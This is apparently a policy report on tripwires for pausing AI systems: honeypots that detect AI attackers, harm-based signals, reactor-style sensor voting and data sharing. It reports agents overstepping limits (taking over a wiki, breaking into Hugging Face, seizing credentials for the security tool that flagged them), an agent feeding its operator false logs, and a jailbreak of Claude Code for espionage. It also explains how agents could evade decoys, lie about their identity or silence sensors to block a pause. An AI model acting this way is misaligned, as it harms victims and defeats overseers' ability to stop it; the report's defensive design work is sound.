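Outsiders can report incidents that an AI company has not disclosed. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published an account of about 17,000 posts that OpenAI agents had made on a German software wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

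Victims can also be slow to detect and report attacks. If an organisation took 10 days to detect an intrusion (the median that Air and colleagues cite) and another 72 hours to report it, the notice would arrive on day 13. That would be far too late to trigger a pause during an attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face.

California and New York let members of the public report incidents, but officials have to review only the reports that developers send. This seems like a mistake for emergencies that other people notice before the developer does. The EU's draft guidance on Article 73 partly addresses this problem. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* explains that if a business using a high-risk system cannot reach the provider, or gets no answer within 24 hours, the duty to report passes to that business.

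Public reports are also the easiest to fake. A rival could report an invented attack, and a program that reads only the form could not detect the fabrication. The two states' bans on false statements about catastrophic risk cover what developers say about their own models, so they would not cover a false accusation against a competitor. A victim's report should therefore count towards triggering a pause only if its details, such as times and network addresses, match the accused developer's logs. Someone other than that developer would have to check the match.

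## Can harm in the outside world serve as a trigger?

Harm in the outside world could seldom serve as a trigger by itself, because it becomes visible late and it is rarely clear whether an AI system caused it. But hospitals, banks, power companies and network operators already record such harm, so a trigger based on their figures would not need access to AI companies. It would also respond to harm done with open-weight models on private machines, which no provider monitors.

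That second advantage is smaller than it looks, because attack figures may rise when criminals run open-weight models on their own computers, and no provider can switch those models off.

### Counting cyberattacks

Security companies and governments already count several kinds of hostile activity on the internet, but each count can rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

| What people count | Who counts it | Another reason for a rise |
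|---|---|---|
| Scans, which look for machines that respond | Network operators and researchers | Someone publishes a flaw, and attackers look for affected machines |
| Intrusion attempts | Server owners and security companies | One network of hijacked computers changes its targets |
| Denial-of-service traffic, which floods a service to knock it offline | Companies that carry web traffic | A criminal hijacks more home devices |
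| Newly exploited flaws | Government cyber agencies | Investigators get better at finding old attacks |

These counts can jump within days. On 21 October 2026, security companies disclosed critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. Hacking attempts then surged into the millions, according to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*. It is unclear whether the attackers used AI. The companies that found the flaws did use it, so a pause then could have taken tools away from defenders.

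Many attack counts come from honeypots, decoy computers that researchers set up to attract attackers and record what they do. Help Net Security's *Non-interactive SSH attacks dominate after login* (2026) describes eleven honeypots that the Czech Technical University ran in Frankfurt for 15 days. Attackers logged in 177,622 times, or about 1,080 times per honeypot per day. In 99.23 per cent of these sessions, the attacker's software ran a single command and left, usually in under a second. The researchers searched every session for mentions of AI and found none.

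Such figures are unstable. In a separate archive of more than 400 million sessions, the share of these brief automated sessions rose by more than 17 percentage points in one month, October 2024, while the total number of sessions also spiked.

### Telling an agent from a script

In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) tried to identify AI agents among the attackers. They worked at Palisade Research, which ran the self-replication tests. Their decoys used ten internet addresses and showed planted instructions to anyone who connected or ran certain common commands. One message described a secret command that required the name of the first US president.

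An ordinary script would ignore that message because it does not understand language. A person could obey it but would need several seconds to read and type, whereas the researchers' own test agents usually replied within 1.7 seconds. The decoy had to check both the content and the speed of a reply, because most scripts were as fast as the agents.

In about three months the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts and 8 potential AI agents, or roughly one agent per million attempts. At least one of the eight often took more than ten seconds between commands and may have been a person. By early 2026 the decoys had recorded more than 21 million attempts and 14 potential agents, 3 of which had passed both tests, according to a study by Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

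Total attacks are therefore a poor trigger. If there had been 8,000 AI attacks in the first three months instead of 8, the total would have grown by only 0.1 per cent.

The real number of AI attackers could be higher, because the method misses any agent that ignores the planted instructions. Newer agents often recognise such instructions as a trick. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar message on five models. None revealed its identity in 30 runs, and in every run the agent recognised the message as an attempt to manipulate it.

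They therefore built decoys that ask for information as part of what looks like normal work. One works as follows:

1. The decoy poses as a server that holds passwords for electricity substations.
2. It refuses to open a session until the visitor names the AI model it is using. It also rejects common false answers, such as models that are no longer in service.
3. Before releasing the passwords, it asks for several short pieces of writing, such as a log entry and a risk assessment.
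4. If the visitor has not given a believable model name, a classifier compares the writing with samples from known models.

With 15 candidate models, this decoy and a similar one identified the right model in 90 to 92 per cent of runs, compared with about 7 per cent for random guessing. The result held when either the agents' task or their control software was new to the classifier.

The researchers then told six of the models to give a false name.

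| Evidence used | No instruction to lie | Told to give a false name |
|---|---|---|
| Model name the agent gives | 95% correct | 8% correct |
| Writing style | 81% correct | 77% correct |
| Name if it belongs to a known model, otherwise writing style | 100% correct | 79% correct |

The last rule worked because the false names belonged to models outside the set of 15. An agent that claimed to be one of the 15 would defeat it. Every attacker in the experiment was an AI agent, so the results show how well the decoys distinguish one model from another, but not how often they would misclassify a person as a model.

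Decoys have so far caught few AI attacks outside the laboratory. Pasquini and colleagues have run their decoys on the open internet at small scale and recorded a few real attack attempts, including one by an agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1. The security company NebuSec put decoys online on 15 November 2026 and had verified five sessions from AI attack tools by the end of the month, the Japanese technology site @IT reports in *ARTEXを3分で陥落 AIハッカーを返り討ちにする“ハッカーほいほい”が有能過ぎた*. Security testers also use such tools, so the five sessions may not have been crimes.

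The clearest evidence came from a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI model. Some attackers look for such models to run their agents at someone else's expense. One agent sent the decoy its full instructions, which allowed up to 100,000 malicious actions without human approval, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*. Symantec found this agent among more than 127,000 requests.

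Decoys are more useful inside a private network, where no one has a legitimate reason to touch them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect almost no false positives there. They suggest placing decoys near GPU clusters, cloud passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, which an agent outside human control would need to keep itself running. A company could also plant files that look like model weights. However, a decoy detects only attackers that touch it. No one yet knows how to tell an agent that has escaped its owner from one that is obeying its owner.

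### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company found that a group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, and confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

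The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude did most of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and needed only two to ten minutes of human attention.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because of its sustained activity. Over the next ten days, the company traced the campaign's extent, banned accounts as it found them, and notified the authorities and some of the affected organisations. It published its findings on 13 November, about two months after detection.

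Attributing the attack meant establishing whether an AI system carried it out, which model it was, and who was directing it. Anthropic could establish the first two from its own usage records. It estimated, based on the pace and volume of requests, that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The agent carried out several operations a second at its peak. As for who was directing it, Anthropic named a state sponsor but published no evidence that outsiders could check.

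The victims would have had difficulty even telling that the attacker was an AI. The attackers mostly used free tools that human hackers also use, such as network scanners and password crackers. A target might have noticed the speed, but ordinary scripts are fast too. Anthropic does not mention any victim that recognised the attacker as an AI. So in the best-documented case of AI-run espionage, the attribution came from inside an AI company. This removes much of the appeal of using outside harm as a trigger, which is that it should work without such access.

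Developers still supply much of this evidence. Anthropic published another misuse report in September 2026, covering more than 30 groups. Outsiders sometimes need luck to identify an AI attacker. In July 2026 the security team Unit 42 analysed a campaign in which an agent chose its own targets after a single instruction from its operator. The investigators had an unusually complete view because the agent had accidentally put its files online, according to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*.

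Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect developers to see less in future, because attackers can divide one operation among several companies' models so that each company sees only part of it. They cite an experiment in which combining two models raised the success rate for producing malicious code to 43 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for a single model.

### How health systems notice an outbreak

Disease matters here because of the fear that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Health authorities notice outbreaks in three main ways.

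| Method | What it measures | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics and hospitals | Symptoms and confirmed cases | Days to two weeks before people fall ill, then about a day for emergency-room records or a week or more for confirmed cases |
| Wastewater | Genetic material from pathogens in sewage | About five to seven days from toilet to result |
| Air sampling | Genetic material from pathogens in the air | About 12 to 36 hours after a release |

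Clinics see every kind of illness, but the first patients with a new disease may appear to have flu. Wastewater testing can reveal infections before people seek care, and it covers people who never see a doctor. However, routine tests detect only a fixed list of pathogens, so they could miss an engineered one. Air sampling is the fastest method, but it works only if the pathogen drifts past a sampler.

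### The false alarms of BioWatch

The United States has run an air-sampling programme called BioWatch in major cities since 2003. Its machines draw air through filters, which workers usually collect once a day. A laboratory then tests the filters for the DNA of a few dangerous organisms, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax.

In 2015 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that BioWatch had produced 149 positive results from 2003 to 2014, none of them linked to an attack. That is about 12 false alarms a year. Precision was zero, but it could not have been higher because there were no attacks to detect.

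In many of these cases, the tests had correctly detected DNA, but it came from organisms that occur naturally in the area or from their harmless relatives. Programme officials therefore objected to calling the results false positives. An automatic pause would not have made that distinction, and all 149 results would have triggered it needlessly. In practice, officials consulted one another after each result before deciding what to do.

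The GAO also found that the Department of Homeland Security lacked reliable information about what BioWatch could detect. Its miss rate was therefore unknown, and despite the many false alarms, the department could not be confident that BioWatch would catch an attack.

In 2014 the department cancelled an automated version of the system that would have cut detection time to about six hours or less. In 2021 the GAO reviewed plans for a faster replacement and warned that pollen, soil and diesel exhaust could produce signals like those of a biological threat.

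### What an outbreak says about AI

Even a correct outbreak alert provides almost no evidence of whether AI was involved. A pathogen's genes may suggest that someone altered it, but not whether that person got help from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague. To find out, investigators would have to identify a suspect and then examine the suspect's computer or an AI company's records. That could take years, as it did when the FBI spent more than eight years investigating who mailed the anthrax letters of 2001.

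Timing is an even bigger problem. Suppose someone uses an AI model in March to plan a biological attack, works in a laboratory until September and then releases a virus. The first patients fall ill ten days later. A pause at that point would come six months after the model was used, and it would not stop the virus from spreading. Doctors and researchers would also lose any AI tools they were using to respond.

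A pause might still prevent a second attack if the same model could help someone else. But that would require evidence that the model helped with the first attack, which the outbreak alert does not provide.

### Power cuts and market crashes

Power grids provide faster signals. Operators measure the grid's frequency continuously, and automatic equipment disconnects some customers if the frequency falls too far. But the measurement does not show why it fell. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, many people suspected a cyberattack. The Spanish government took about seven weeks to publish an investigation that ruled one out.

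Financial prices have the same weakness. US regulators took almost five months to publish their account of the 2010 flash crash. Power grids and stock exchanges already have their own circuit breakers for these emergencies, which trip whatever the cause. Pausing AI services would add protection only if AI were involved, and that takes weeks to establish.

### What a late pause can still do

By the time people can see harm and attribute it to AI, a pause can only limit further harm. How much it can limit depends on whether the harm would continue without the AI system. If an agent is breaking into computers, its provider can stop the attack by cutting the agent off, unless it has left other software running. A virus created with AI's help would keep spreading after a pause.

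Whether harm is a useful trigger also depends on how it is spread over time. Suppose an agent attacks 30 organisations one after another at a steady pace over 60 days. If investigators identify it on day 20 and the provider stops it, about 20 organisations escape. If it attacks all 30 on the first day, stopping it on day 20 spares none of them. Claude Code attacked several targets at once in the 2025 campaign, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect cheap agents to make simultaneous attacks more common.

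A pause triggered after harm has occurred could still do a lot of good by preventing a repeat. Anthropic's bans came too late for the organisations already breached, but they ended the group's use of those accounts. Barnett and colleagues include a plan called "Last-minute Wake-up" for a world in which leaders act only after substantial harm. It begins with an emergency response, followed by worldwide monitoring of AI computing. A pause at that stage would aim to prevent the next disaster, and leaders would have time to order it themselves.

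Late signals can also confirm earlier ones. If an alarm inside an AI company has already started a short pause, a matching intrusion recorded by a victim is strong evidence that the danger was real. Hugging Face's monitoring could have provided this evidence in July 2026 if OpenAI had paused its agents on an earlier warning.

### The four tests

| Signal | Measurability | Timeliness | Spoofing | False alarms |
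|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cyberattacks | Good at one site, poor across the internet | Minutes, but attribution takes much longer | Easy to fake with hijacked computers | Very frequent |
| Public decoy that identifies AI agents | Fair | Minutes if the agent takes the bait | An agent can claim to be another model | Unknown |
| Decoy inside a private network | Good | Immediate, but only if the agent touches it | An insider could touch it on purpose | Rare |
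| Disease surveillance | Good for known pathogens | Hours to weeks | Harmless relatives of a pathogen could fool an air sampler | Frequent for air sampling |
| Grid or market disturbance | Very good | Seconds | Hard to fake on a grid, easier in a thinly traded market | Frequent, since most disturbances have other causes |

Spoofing would be especially dangerous if a trigger paused whichever model a public decoy identified. In tests by Pasquini and colleagues, agents told to lie gave their assigned false name in 92 per cent of runs. A vandal could tell agents to name a competitor's model and so shut down an innocent company. Agents could also hide by recognising decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attack agent that recognised common decoys 97 per cent of the time when its instructions listed the clues to look for, and 19 per cent of the time when they didn't.

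Of these signals, only the decoy inside a private network looks good enough to start a pause without human review. The pause could be limited to stopping the one agent that opened a fake password file and suspending its access until someone finds out why it did so.

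## Would requiring several signals to agree prevent false pauses?

Requiring several signals to agree would prevent most false pauses caused by a faulty sensor. It would prevent far fewer of those caused by harmless activity, because a product launch or an authorised security test can set off several sensors at once. Nuclear engineers have decades of experience with coincidence voting, a rule that triggers a shutdown only when at least *k* of *n* sensors agree, and their records show when it works and when it fails.

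### How a reactor decides to shut down

A reactor trip drops control rods into the core, which stops the nuclear reaction. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains how one common design starts a trip automatically. For the pressure of the cooling water, it works as follows:

1. Four sensors measure the pressure separately.
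2. Each reading goes to an electronic switch with a preset limit, such as 2,385 pounds per square inch. The switch turns its output off when the reading reaches the limit.
3. Two separate logic circuits check how many of the four outputs are off.
4. If at least two are off, each logic circuit cuts the current to a coil that holds a circuit breaker closed.
5. The breakers open, the equipment holding up the control rods loses power, and the rods fall.

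Opening either breaker shuts down the reactor, so a fault in one logic circuit does not prevent a shutdown. Three sensors measure some quantities, and two of them must agree to trigger a shutdown. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* explains that having spare sensors lets staff test one while the reactor is running and prevents a single broken sensor from shutting it down.

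The four channels have separate wiring routes, equipment racks and power supplies, so one local fault should not affect them all. The plant's ordinary control systems use some of the same readings but receive them through one-way isolating equipment, which prevents a short circuit in those systems from reaching the protection system.

The reactor can also trip on other quantities, such as the level of neutron radiation. Each quantity has its own limit and its own vote, and any one of them can shut the reactor down, so the pressure sensors and the radiation sensors don't have to agree.

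Current holds the breakers closed, so a loss of power trips the reactor. The NRC calls this the most likely way for the protection system to fail. The design is fail-safe, meaning that it moves to a safe state when it fails. Emergency cooling relays, by contrast, need power to start the pumps and open the valves. So even in a reactor, engineers do not make every safety action start by default.

### How often reactors trip by mistake

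Quinn, Bockhorst and colleagues (2012), in *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience*, searched the records of 383 US reactor trips between January 2007 and July 2012 and found 96 that a better design might have prevented. Only 16 of these came from the protection system itself. With about 100 reactors operating, that is roughly one such trip per reactor every 35 years. The figure is approximate because the search may have left out some false trips and at least one of the 16 followed a real fall in water level.

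Testing or maintenance was under way in 15 of the 16 cases. Technicians often put a channel into its tripped position before they test it, which supplies one of the two votes needed for a shutdown. A vote from any one of the other three channels is then enough. At the Braidwood 2 reactor in 2009, a momentary spike on one channel shut the reactor down because another channel was already tripped for a test.

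In five cases, half of the conditions for a trip were already present and nobody knew. Quinn and colleagues suggest an indicator that shows this automatically. An AI operator should also show staff every vote, including single votes that do not start a pause. AI companies change their software much more often than power stations replace sensors, so their triggers could spend a lot of time in this weakened state.

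### The formula for two out of three

In the earlier example, a single sensor had a 0.1 per cent chance of a false trip at each hourly check, which produced 8.8 false trips a year. Suppose an operator installs three such sensors and requires two to agree. Let *p* be the chance that one sensor gives a false reading at a given check, and assume for now that the sensors fail independently.

There are three possible pairs of sensors. The chance that a particular pair is wrong while the third sensor is right is p²(1 − p), and the chance that all three are wrong is p³. The chance of a false trip is therefore

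3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

With *p* at 0.001, this is about 3 in a million per check, or 0.03 false trips a year. The same formula gives the chance of catching an emergency. If each sensor detects 90 per cent of emergencies, two or more will detect 97 per cent of them (3 × 0.9² − 2 × 0.9³).

The table compares several rules, assuming one emergency in ten years.

| Rule | False trips a year | Emergencies caught | Precision |
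|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 8.8 | 90% | 1% |
| 1 of 3 | 26 | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03 | 97% | 79% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.00001 | 73% | Almost 100% |
| 2 of 4 | 0.05 | 99.6% | 65% |

Two out of three does better than one sensor on both kinds of error, which is rare in the design of alarms.

Requiring two of three sensors to agree improves detection only if each sensor's chance of detecting an emergency, *d*, is above one half, because only then is 3d² − 2d³ larger than *d*. If each sensor caught 27 per cent of emergencies, the three would catch only 18 per cent. The detection rate of Kimpson and colleagues' building meter was no better than 27 per cent on five-minute windows against the hardest disguise, so an AI adversary could plausibly push a sensor's detection rate below one half.

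### When one cause fools several sensors

A common-cause failure occurs when one fault or attack makes several sensors wrong at once. In a guide to risk analysis, the NRC uses the term only for shared failures whose causes engineers have not modeled individually. Engineers can often remove a cause they know about, so the estimate of common-cause failures has to cover the causes they have overlooked.

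Let β be the share of each sensor's false readings that affect all three sensors together. The chance of a false trip at each check is then approximately

βp + 3[(1 − β)p]².

The first term soon dominates because it contains *p* rather than *p* squared. If a tenth of false readings share a cause, the first term accounts for 0.88 of the roughly 0.9 false trips a year.

| Share of false readings with a common cause | False trips a year | Precision |
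|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 79% |
| 1% | 0.11 | 46% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 10% |
| 50% | 4.4 | 2% |

With these figures, detection stays at 97 per cent. Requiring all three sensors to agree would not solve the problem. If a tenth of false readings were shared, there would still be 0.88 false trips a year, and the rule would catch only 73 per cent of emergencies.

Reactor data show the same effect on missed emergencies. *Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1998) used records from 1984 to 1995 to estimate that the Westinghouse system would fail to shut a reactor down about 2 times in every 100,000 times it was needed. Common-cause failures accounted for about 95 per cent of that estimate.

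The largest contribution, 46 per cent, came from a pair of circuit cards that pass the result of the vote to the breakers. In 1989, maintenance work damaged both cards at one plant while the reactor was shut down, but staff found the fault before restarting it. More pressure sensors would not have helped, because the cards come after the vote.

A manual shutdown button reduced the estimated failure rate by about 75 per cent, mainly because its signal bypasses those cards. An AI company could get a similar benefit from a manual stop that uses a different network and different passwords from the automatic one. If both relied on the same login server, a fault in that server could disable both.

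Nobody has a reliable value of β for AI signals. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* covers US reactor shutdowns since 2011 and links to the report on each one. AI companies would need a comparable record of their alarms, with the cause of each, before anyone could trust a calculated false-trip rate.

### Why reactor voting does not transfer directly

Reactor engineers require several sensors to agree mainly to guard against faulty instruments. If one of four pressure sensors measuring the same water reads much higher than the rest, it is probably broken. Many false AI alarms, however, come from sensors that correctly measure harmless activity. If a large backup left the building, three data counters on the same cable would all record it correctly, so requiring them to agree would not prevent a false pause.

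About half of the alerts at the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied were of this kind. If half of an AI sensor's false readings had a harmless cause that its duplicates also detected, a two-out-of-three rule would still produce 4.4 false trips a year. Duplicate sensors help guard against broken equipment, but they cannot distinguish a backup from a theft.

Distinguishing them requires a second signal of a different kind, such as a behavioural monitor that reads an agent's commands. The two signals should also have different causes of false alarms. A backup sets off the data counter and a security test sets off the monitor, and these would seldom happen together on an ordinary day. They are more likely to coincide when a new model is released, because staff may copy its weights to another data centre while testers are attacking it.

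In a reactor, each measured quantity can trigger a shutdown on its own. If an AI pause instead required different quantities to agree, an emergency that showed up in only one of them would never trigger it. For instance, a rule that also required unusual computing use might not have triggered a pause while OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Signals of an AI emergency may also arrive seconds, days or months apart, whereas excess pressure reaches all the sensors in a reactor at almost the same moment. Gruetzemacher suggests that catastrophic incidents may often be easier to detect than smaller ones. That would favour voting, because a very large incident should affect many signals. But waiting for an incident to grow that large gives up the early warning that a trigger is supposed to provide.

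### What waiting for a second signal costs

Consider a trigger against the theft of a 1-terabyte model. It requires two of these three signals:

- more than 50 gigabytes leaving the protected network
- a behavioural monitor's flag on an agent's recent commands
- an agent opening a decoy password file

If a thief avoids the decoy, only two signals remain, and both must fire to trigger a pause. If each independently detects 90 per cent of thefts, the trigger catches 81 per cent. The trigger also has to wait for the slower signal, which would be the monitor if it reviewed commands in batches.

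| Time until the monitor's flag | Share of the model gone at 1 gigabit per second | Share gone at 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| No flag needed | 5% | 5% |
| 10 minutes | 7.5% | 75% |
| 30 minutes | 23% | All |
| 2 hours | 90% | All |

On the faster connection, requiring agreement from a monitor that reports every half hour would reduce false trips but make the trigger almost useless. The data counter should therefore be able to close the connection by itself. Requiring signals to agree makes more sense before also stopping other work.

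A trigger also needs a rule for how long each signal counts after it appears. In the July case, agents created unauthorised administrator accounts on 26 June, a port sweep followed on 27 June, and the package store failed on 4 July. A rule requiring two of these three signals would have triggered a pause on 27 June, but only if the first signal still counted. Requiring all three would have delayed the pause by another week.

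Keeping votes in force makes chance agreement more likely. If each vote lasts for *w* checks, two votes overlap when they start fewer than *w* checks apart, in either order. That gives 2w − 1 possible time differences for each of the three pairs, so the chance of a false trip per check is approximately

3(2w − 1)p².

With hourly checks and votes that last a day, *w* is 24 and there are about 1.2 false trips a year instead of 0.03. Precision falls to about 7 per cent, even if no two false readings share a cause. If votes lasted a week and staff cleared them after each false trip, there would be about 5.5 false trips a year, and most of the benefit of voting would be lost.

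Some signals avoid this problem because they detect a lasting condition. An unauthorised account exists until somebody removes it, so the trigger can check for it again every hour. But a port sweep may be over in minutes, so the trigger has to keep counting it long enough for another signal to arrive.

### Silencing sensors or forcing a trip

An AI system trying to escape might silence the sensors to prevent a pause, while a rival company might fake an emergency to trigger one. Raising *k*, the number of signals that must agree, makes a pause harder to fake but easier to block.

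If a pause requires *k* of *n* sensors to raise an alarm, an attacker has to fake *k* alarms to force a pause, or silence n − k + 1 sensors to prevent one, since that leaves only k − 1 working. In the table, a silent sensor counts as a vote to carry on.

| Rule | Sensors to fake to force a trip | Sensors to silence to prevent one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
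| 2 of 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |

The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so changing *k* can only shift protection from one attack to the other. Improving both requires more sensors. Requiring three out of three sensors to agree is an especially bad choice against an AI system that might hide, since disabling one sensor would disable the trigger.

These numbers overstate the protection if one password controls several sensors. In July, agents obtained credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert about them. An intruder who gets a password that controls every sensor can defeat any voting rule. The sensors therefore need separate passwords and preferably separate hardware, much as a reactor's channels have separate wiring and power.

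Some reactors divide four sensors into two pairs and shut down only when at least one sensor in each pair signals a problem, which the Union of Concerned Scientists calls "one out of two taken twice". For an AI trigger, the developer could control one pair and an outside body the other, so neither could force a pause alone. However, either could prevent a pause by switching off its pair.

An attacker could also wait for maintenance. When one sensor is in its tripped position for a test, a two-out-of-three rule needs only one more vote, so a single fake alarm would start a pause. Operators should therefore keep their maintenance schedules private.

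A more patient attacker might fake the same sensor's alarm every few days. No pause would follow, but staff would have to investigate each alarm and might eventually exclude that sensor. The attacker could then more easily avoid detection by the remaining two. An operator who removes a sensor because it gives too many false alarms should replace it, even if the others seem to be working.

Voting is much better suited to the accidental emergencies Gruetzemacher describes than to adversarial ones. It assumes that sensors fail independently, but an AI system working against its operators could attack them together.

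### Whether silence should count as a vote to stop

A sensor may go silent because of a software fault, planned maintenance or sabotage. Each sensor should send a signed message at regular intervals even when nothing is wrong, so that silence isn't mistaken for a normal reading. Each message should also carry a new number, or an intruder could block the sensor and replay old messages.

The table uses the figures from the original example to show how the rule for handling a silent sensor affects the other two in a two-out-of-three system. The last row shows the benefit of starting with a fourth sensor.

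| Treatment of the silent sensor | Rule for the remaining sensors | False trips at a yearly rate | Emergencies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote to stop | 1 of 2 | 17.5 | 99% |
| Vote to carry on | 2 of 2 | 0.009 | 81% |
| Removed from a 2-of-4 system | 2 of 3 | 0.03 | 97% |

Counting a sensor that stops reporting as a vote to pause makes the system fail safe, like a reactor's breakers. An intruder who cut two sensors' connections would start a pause instead of disabling the trigger. To go undetected, the intruder would have to make the sensors report convincing normal readings, which is usually harder than cutting a cable.

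The disadvantage is that computer networks often lose contact for harmless reasons. If each sensor were silent for a random 1 per cent of hours, a two-out-of-three system would have about three false trips a year, more than 100 times as many as before. A failure of their shared network would silence all three and start a pause immediately. A vandal could also force a trip easily, because flooding a connection takes less skill than faking a reading.

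A short grace period would remove many of these false trips, but in five minutes an attacker could copy 38 per cent of a 1-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit connection. It is safer to block large transfers on that connection as soon as the counter stops reporting. A trigger that could halt a whole service should wait until the counter has been silent for a while, or for a second signal, because a mistake would affect many more people.

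Planned maintenance needs a different rule. Many reactors can bypass a channel for a limited time instead of putting it in the tripped position, according to Quinn and colleagues. An AI operator with four sensors could likewise bypass one and require two of the other three to agree. If a sensor went silent and staff had not announced it beforehand, that would count as a vote to stop.

That exception would let an insider disable the trigger by announcing maintenance on every sensor at once. In a reactor, technicians can bypass one of the two breakers to test it, but if they try to bypass both, the bypasses open automatically. An AI trigger could likewise allow only one announced absence at a time and count any further absence as a vote to stop.

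## Who holds the data, and could it be shared in real time?

Most of the data a trigger would need already exists, but it is spread across at least nine kinds of organisation. None of them normally sees both what an AI system is doing and what harm follows. They could exchange simple alarms within seconds using existing technology. As of early December 2026, no known arrangement did this for AI, mainly because no law requires these organisations to take part and most would gain little from it.

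### What each holder can see

The last column of the table gives the usual position in the United States, where contracts and state rules add many exceptions.

| Holder | What it can see | Usual delay | May it share the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Requests, agents' actions and written reasoning on its own systems | Seconds for automatic counts; months if staff find an incident in old logs | Its own counts, yes; customers' messages, rarely |
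| Cloud company | Which customer rents which chips, and the traffic they send | Seconds to minutes | Totals, yes; individual customers' records, with limits |
| Data-centre operator | Each tenant's power use and network connections | Seconds | Only as its contracts with tenants allow |
| Electricity utility | Power drawn from the grid by a whole site | Minutes to a day | Usually only with the customer's consent |
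| Chip maker | Who first bought the chips | Days to months | Sales records are confidential, though export rules require some disclosure to government |
| Network operator | Volume, timing and addresses of traffic, but not encrypted contents | Seconds | Contents, generally no; other records, under conditions |
| Security firm | Attacks on its customers and its decoys | Seconds to days | Technical details of threats, yes, if contracts allow |
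| Victim | Damage to its own systems | Minutes to months | Yes, after removing other people's personal details |
| Government agency | Incident reports, intelligence and harm to the public | Days to months | Unclassified material, often; classified material, only with cleared people |

Some of these data holders see less than they appear to. Chips change hands after the first sale, so Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global chip registry, identity checks on buyers and later checks on the chips' location. A regulator would then know where the chips were, but not what they were running. A utility's meter doesn't measure power generated on site, so it would read zero if a data centre's chips were running only on backup power. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) mentions two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their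 grid connection.

An organisation can also hold records without knowing what they contain. OpenAI's review of past incidents covered 50 petabytes of data, and AI flagged material for people to examine, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. At a workshop run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in May 2026, participants warned that ordinary network monitoring may miss an agent's unauthorised actions. They wanted telemetry on models' reasoning and common formats for incident reports, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Without a common format, one organisation's software could not act on another's alarm.

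### Cause in one place, effect in another

Developers often have the earliest signal, and a pause would often stop their own work. In July, OpenAI had the early alert about a port sweep, while Hugging Face had the evidence of the break-in.

The same split occurred in a much less serious case that month, when an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The police had the message from the start but no obvious reason to connect it with an AI test. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not detect the tip until late September and told the police in early October. Another test produced 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, and the department had the forms but not the Anthropic records that explained them.

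Colgan and colleagues imagine a harder case, in which a developer licenses a model to a smaller firm that adapts it for hacking and runs it in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations while feeding its operator false logs, so the operator's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer has no control over the hardware. Each victim might know only about its own intrusion, so someone would have to compare many victims' records and trace the traffic back to one data centre.

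With open-weight models, there may be no developer who can supply the data. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June demonstration by University of Toronto researchers in which publicly available models powered a worm (a program that spreads itself between devices) that changed its strategy as it spread. The paper calls for independent incident reporting to cover such systems. Network operators, security firms and victims would hold most of the useful data about a worm like this.

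### Three ways to combine the data

Pooled data can reveal a change that no single holder would notice. Suppose ten companies each see agent activity one standard deviation above normal in the same hour. If readings are normally distributed, any one company would see a reading at least that high by chance about one hour in six. If the companies are of similar size and their ordinary variations are independent, the combined total is √10, or about 3.2, standard deviations above normal, which would happen by chance only about one hour in 1,300. Pooling helps less if the same holiday or product launch affects all ten.

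The most direct method is a central feed of raw readings:

1. Every holder measures the same quantity in the same units.
2. It adds the time and a digital signature, then sends the reading to a central processor.
3. The processor adds up the readings and compares the total with a threshold.
4. If the total is above the threshold, the processor sends the order to pause.

The readings would have to be counts rather than full logs. Sending 50 petabytes over a 10-gigabit connection would take about 463 days.

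Under a system of local rules, the data stay where they are:

1. The holders agree on a rule, such as an alarm when any agent creates an administrator account.
2. Each holder runs the rule on its own data.
3. When the rule fires, the holder's software sends a short signed message with the type of alarm and the time.
4. A central body counts the alarms and starts a pause when enough of them agree.

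Having each company monitor only its own data is much easier to set up than a central feed, but it misses activity split among several companies. If the rule called for an alarm whenever one customer rented 1,000 chips, a customer with 200 chips at each of ten cloud companies would have 2,000 without setting off any alarm. A central feed could add them up if the companies had checked the customer's identity and used the same identifier.

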